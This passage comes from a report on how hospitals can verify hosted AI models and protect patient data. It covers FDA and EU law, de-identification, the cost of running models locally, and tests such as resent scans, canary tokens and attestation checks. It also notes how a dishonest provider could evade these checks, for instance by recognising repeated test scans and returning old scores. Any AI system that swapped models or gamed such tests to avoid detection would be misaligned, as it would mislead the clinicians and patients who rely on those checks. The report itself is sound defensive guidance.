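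The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the device's labelling to tell users that a plan exists, which changes have been made, and how they will learn of new ones, for instance through a version history. A hospital can ask for this history and check it against the version its doctors tested, but it still relies on the manufacturer to report changes honestly.

The rules fit general-purpose language models less well. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the paper is a set of 26 questions for the public, not guidance. One topic is whether the developer of a general-purpose model could file information about it with the FDA for device manufacturers to refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical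 use, and that each manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

Like the hospital, a manufacturer that builds its product on someone else's hosted model can't see which model produces the predictions. It would be legally responsible for a change it might not detect.

Hospitals and manufacturers also disagree about who should do the testing. Groups representing care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). OpenAI's addendum makes testing the customer's duty. The FDA may clarify the rules soon, since AI is among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next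 year*).

### The law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. A hospital may use it for diagnosis and treatment under a duty of professional secrecy. A provider that processes the data on the hospital's behalf needs a contract limiting it to the hospital's instructions, and needs the hospital's permission to use subcontractors. The permission requirement would be hard to meet with a gateway that chooses among unnamed providers. Sending the data outside the EU requires additional safeguards, unless the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate.

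Hospitals often pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes and keeping the list that links the two. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether coded data still counts as personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It gave the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte under codes and kept the key.

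The court held that such data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the people. The SRB could identify them, so it had to tell them who might receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

Coded scans are still personal data for a hospital that holds the key, and the hospital has to tell patients about the provider. The provider might be able to argue that the scans are not personal data for the provider itself. That argument is weak if the accompanying notes contain enough detail to identify somebody, so the hospital should insist on a full data-processing contract anyway.

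The EU's AI Act also covers integrity. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, as most diagnostic software is. The manufacturer must design such a system to keep automatic logs and to perform accurately and consistently. The hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions, have trained staff oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

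The Act's original text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed allowing a delay until 2 August 2028. A hospital signing a multi-year contract should include the duties now, since they will probably take effect before it expires.

### Removing patients' identities

A hospital can reduce the harm from a leak by removing identifying details from records before sending them. HIPAA no longer protects records once they are de-identified, which the hospital can do in two ways. It can remove 18 listed types of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs and all dates more precise than a year, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

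Chest scans contain identifiers in several places. The file's header usually lists the patient's name, birth date and record number, which software can easily delete. Some machines also write the name into the image itself, where the software has to find and cover it. The anatomy remains after both steps, so someone who has another X-ray of the same patient, labeled with their name, may be able to match the two by the shape of the ribs, an old fracture or a pacemaker.

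Doctors' notes are harder to clean because identifiers can appear anywhere and in any form. Suppose a note contains 12 identifiers and the software has a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all 12 is 0.99¹², or about 89%. A hospital that sends 900 such notes a day would send about 100 that still contain an identifier. The software may also fail to recognise a phrase such as "the driver in Tuesday's bus crash" as an identifier, although readers of the local newspaper could identify the patient from it.

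Removing details can also make the diagnosis worse. A model that compares two scans needs the number of months between them. The hospital can preserve this interval by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same secret number of days. It would then need an expert's approval under HIPAA, because the shifted dates still give more detail than the year alone.

De-identification therefore works best as a second layer of protection. It suits single X-rays much better than long histories, and the hospital should still treat whatever it sends as confidential.

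### Running the model in the hospital

The hospital can avoid most of these problems by running the model itself. It then knows which file it loaded, and the scans never leave the building.

This is easy for a small image classifier. The chest X-ray model in the encryption study is about 28 megabytes and took 0.3 seconds per image without encryption. At that speed, a day's 100 scans would take half a minute.

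A vendor may not want to hand over its weights. Soin and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which the vendor installs the model in the hospital as a sealed package. The vendor may encrypt the weights file, disable the administrator's account inside the package, and block incoming connections. A determined engineer at the hospital could probably still extract the weights, so the vendor also relies on the contract.

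A large language model is more expensive. An open model with 70 billion weights needs two 80-gigabyte processors. With round numbers for the prices, the yearly costs might be:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $100,000, replaced after four years | $25,000 |
| Electricity | 2 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $2,600 |
| Staff | Half of an engineer's time | $75,000 |
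| Total | | $102,600 |

At 900 queries a day, this comes to 31 cents per query. A busy provider could run the same model on rented processors for about 0.04 cents per query in rental fees, because many customers would share them. The hospital's machine would be idle most of the time, and nearly three quarters of the money would pay for the engineer. Ten hospitals that shared the server and the engineer would pay about 3 cents per query. Sharing favours the large hospital groups that already use more AI, and a small independent hospital may find a hosted model more realistic.

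Running a model locally has other drawbacks. The strongest closed models are not available this way. The hospital must also install security updates, and would itself have had to fix a flaw like the one in SGLang. It should compare the fingerprint of the downloaded weights with the one the developer published, and test the model on its own patients.

The law on models that hospitals build for themselves may also change. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should not be treated as commercial devices or left unregulated.

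### Checks for a small image classifier

If the vendor insists on hosting a small classifier, the hospital should ask for the FDA's authorisation, any approved plan for changes, and a commitment to the exact weights its doctors tested. The contract should require notice before every change. It should also set a deadline for reporting breaches, since HIPAA lets a business associate take up to 60 days.

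The hospital's software should remove the header and any text in the image before sending each scan. If the provider uses a TEE, the software should also check the attestation and refuse to send the scan if the check fails.

The best regular test is to resend old scans and compare their scores. Unlike a chatbot, an image classifier normally gives the same scan the same score every time, apart from small rounding differences. During the doctors' evaluation, the hospital can save the scores for a few hundred de-identified scans. It can then resend 50 of them each week, mixed with that day's patient scans. If a scan's score was 0.731 in March and is 0.655 in June, something has changed.

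This test is far more sensitive than counting missed tumours. Even if the provider diverts only one scan in ten, the chance that all 50 test scans reach the advertised model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The hospital should first measure how much the advertised model's scores vary on the same scan, so that it doesn't mistake rounding differences for a change of model. A dishonest provider could recognise a repeated scan and return the old score, but only by keeping some record of earlier scans, which a zero-data-retention contract should forbid.

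When the vendor announces a new version, the hospital can test it on 150 or more past tumour cases before using it for patients. The hospital already knows the diagnoses in these cases, so it doesn't have to wait for 3,000 new scans. It also needs healthy scans to check for false alarms.

### Checks for a large language model

For a hosted language model, the contract should name the version, the number format and any hidden instructions, and treat an undisclosed change to any of them as a breach. The hospital should also ask how long the provider will keep that version available, because doctors need time to test a replacement before they lose the model they have already tested.

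The hospital should choose a provider with attested hardware if it can. Besides checking the signature, its software should confirm that the evidence covers the graphics processors and the weights, that the chip's certificate has not been revoked, and that the machine is not in a developer mode like the one at Phala. The hospital should also switch off features that send text elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's guide forbids using web search with patient records in ChatGPT Enterprise, because the search may pass information to companies outside the HIPAA contract.

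A language model can give different answers to the same query, so the hospital can't just look for identical scores. If the model is open, the hospital or an auditor can use a test like *API-TAIL*, with 200 invented patient notes. If the model is closed, the hospital has to compare new answers with those it saved during the evaluation, which is a weaker test.

A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce between two and three false alarms a year. The hospital can require a second failure on fresh notes before it accuses anyone. If the two tests are independent, false alarms drop to about one every eight years, but a model that really has been swapped must also fail both tests to be detected.

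Some of the invented notes can double as canary tokens if they include a phone number that the hospital monitors.

### Checks for a model behind a gateway

A hospital should avoid sending patient records through a gateway unless it has a strong reason to. If it uses one, it should fix a single provider in the settings, turn off automatic switching to others, and exclude endpoints that retain data or use a numerical precision its doctors haven't tested. The hospital needs a HIPAA contract with the gateway, and the gateway needs one with the provider.

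The hospital's own contract with the model's developer may not cover queries sent through a gateway. OpenAI's addendum applies only to accounts that OpenAI has approved for patient data, and a gateway typically sends requests from its own account.

Some gateways forward encrypted queries to a TEE without reading them. With these gateways, the hospital's software has to verify the attestation of the machine running the model. It also has to send the hospital's own key inside the encryption to avoid the flaw found at Venice.

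The hospital should test each route separately, using different canary tokens for each. It can also send the same test notes directly to the provider. If the direct answers match the saved ones but the gateway's don't, the fault probably lies with the gateway or with a provider the gateway hasn't disclosed.

### When a check fails

A failed attestation or proof should stop the query automatically, before the hospital sends the record or uses the answer. If a statistical test fails, the hospital should repeat it at once and, in the meantime, have radiologists read scans without relying on the model. The hospital should save the test queries, answers, times and attestations itself, since the provider may have promised to delete its copies.

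If the second test also fails, the hospital should switch to its fallback and work out which patients the fault may have affected. With weekly tests and 100 scans a day, up to 700 patients have had scans since the last successful test. In the lung example, 35 of them would have tumours, and a complete swap would have caused about two extra misses. The model would have cleared about 600 of the 700 scans. Radiologists could reread those 600 in 20 hours, at two minutes each. With monthly tests, they might have to reread about 2,600 scans, which would take 86 hours, so testing weekly is worth the small effort.

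The hospital should also report the problem. If a device may have caused or contributed to a serious injury, US hospitals generally have ten working days to tell the manufacturer. For a death, they must tell the FDA as well.

A leak requires a different response because the hospital can't take the records back. It should stop sending records over that route, replace any passwords those records contained, and find out which patients' data the provider held. Under HIPAA, it has at most 60 days after discovering a breach to notify those patients. Under the GDPR, it normally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, and must tell the patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high.
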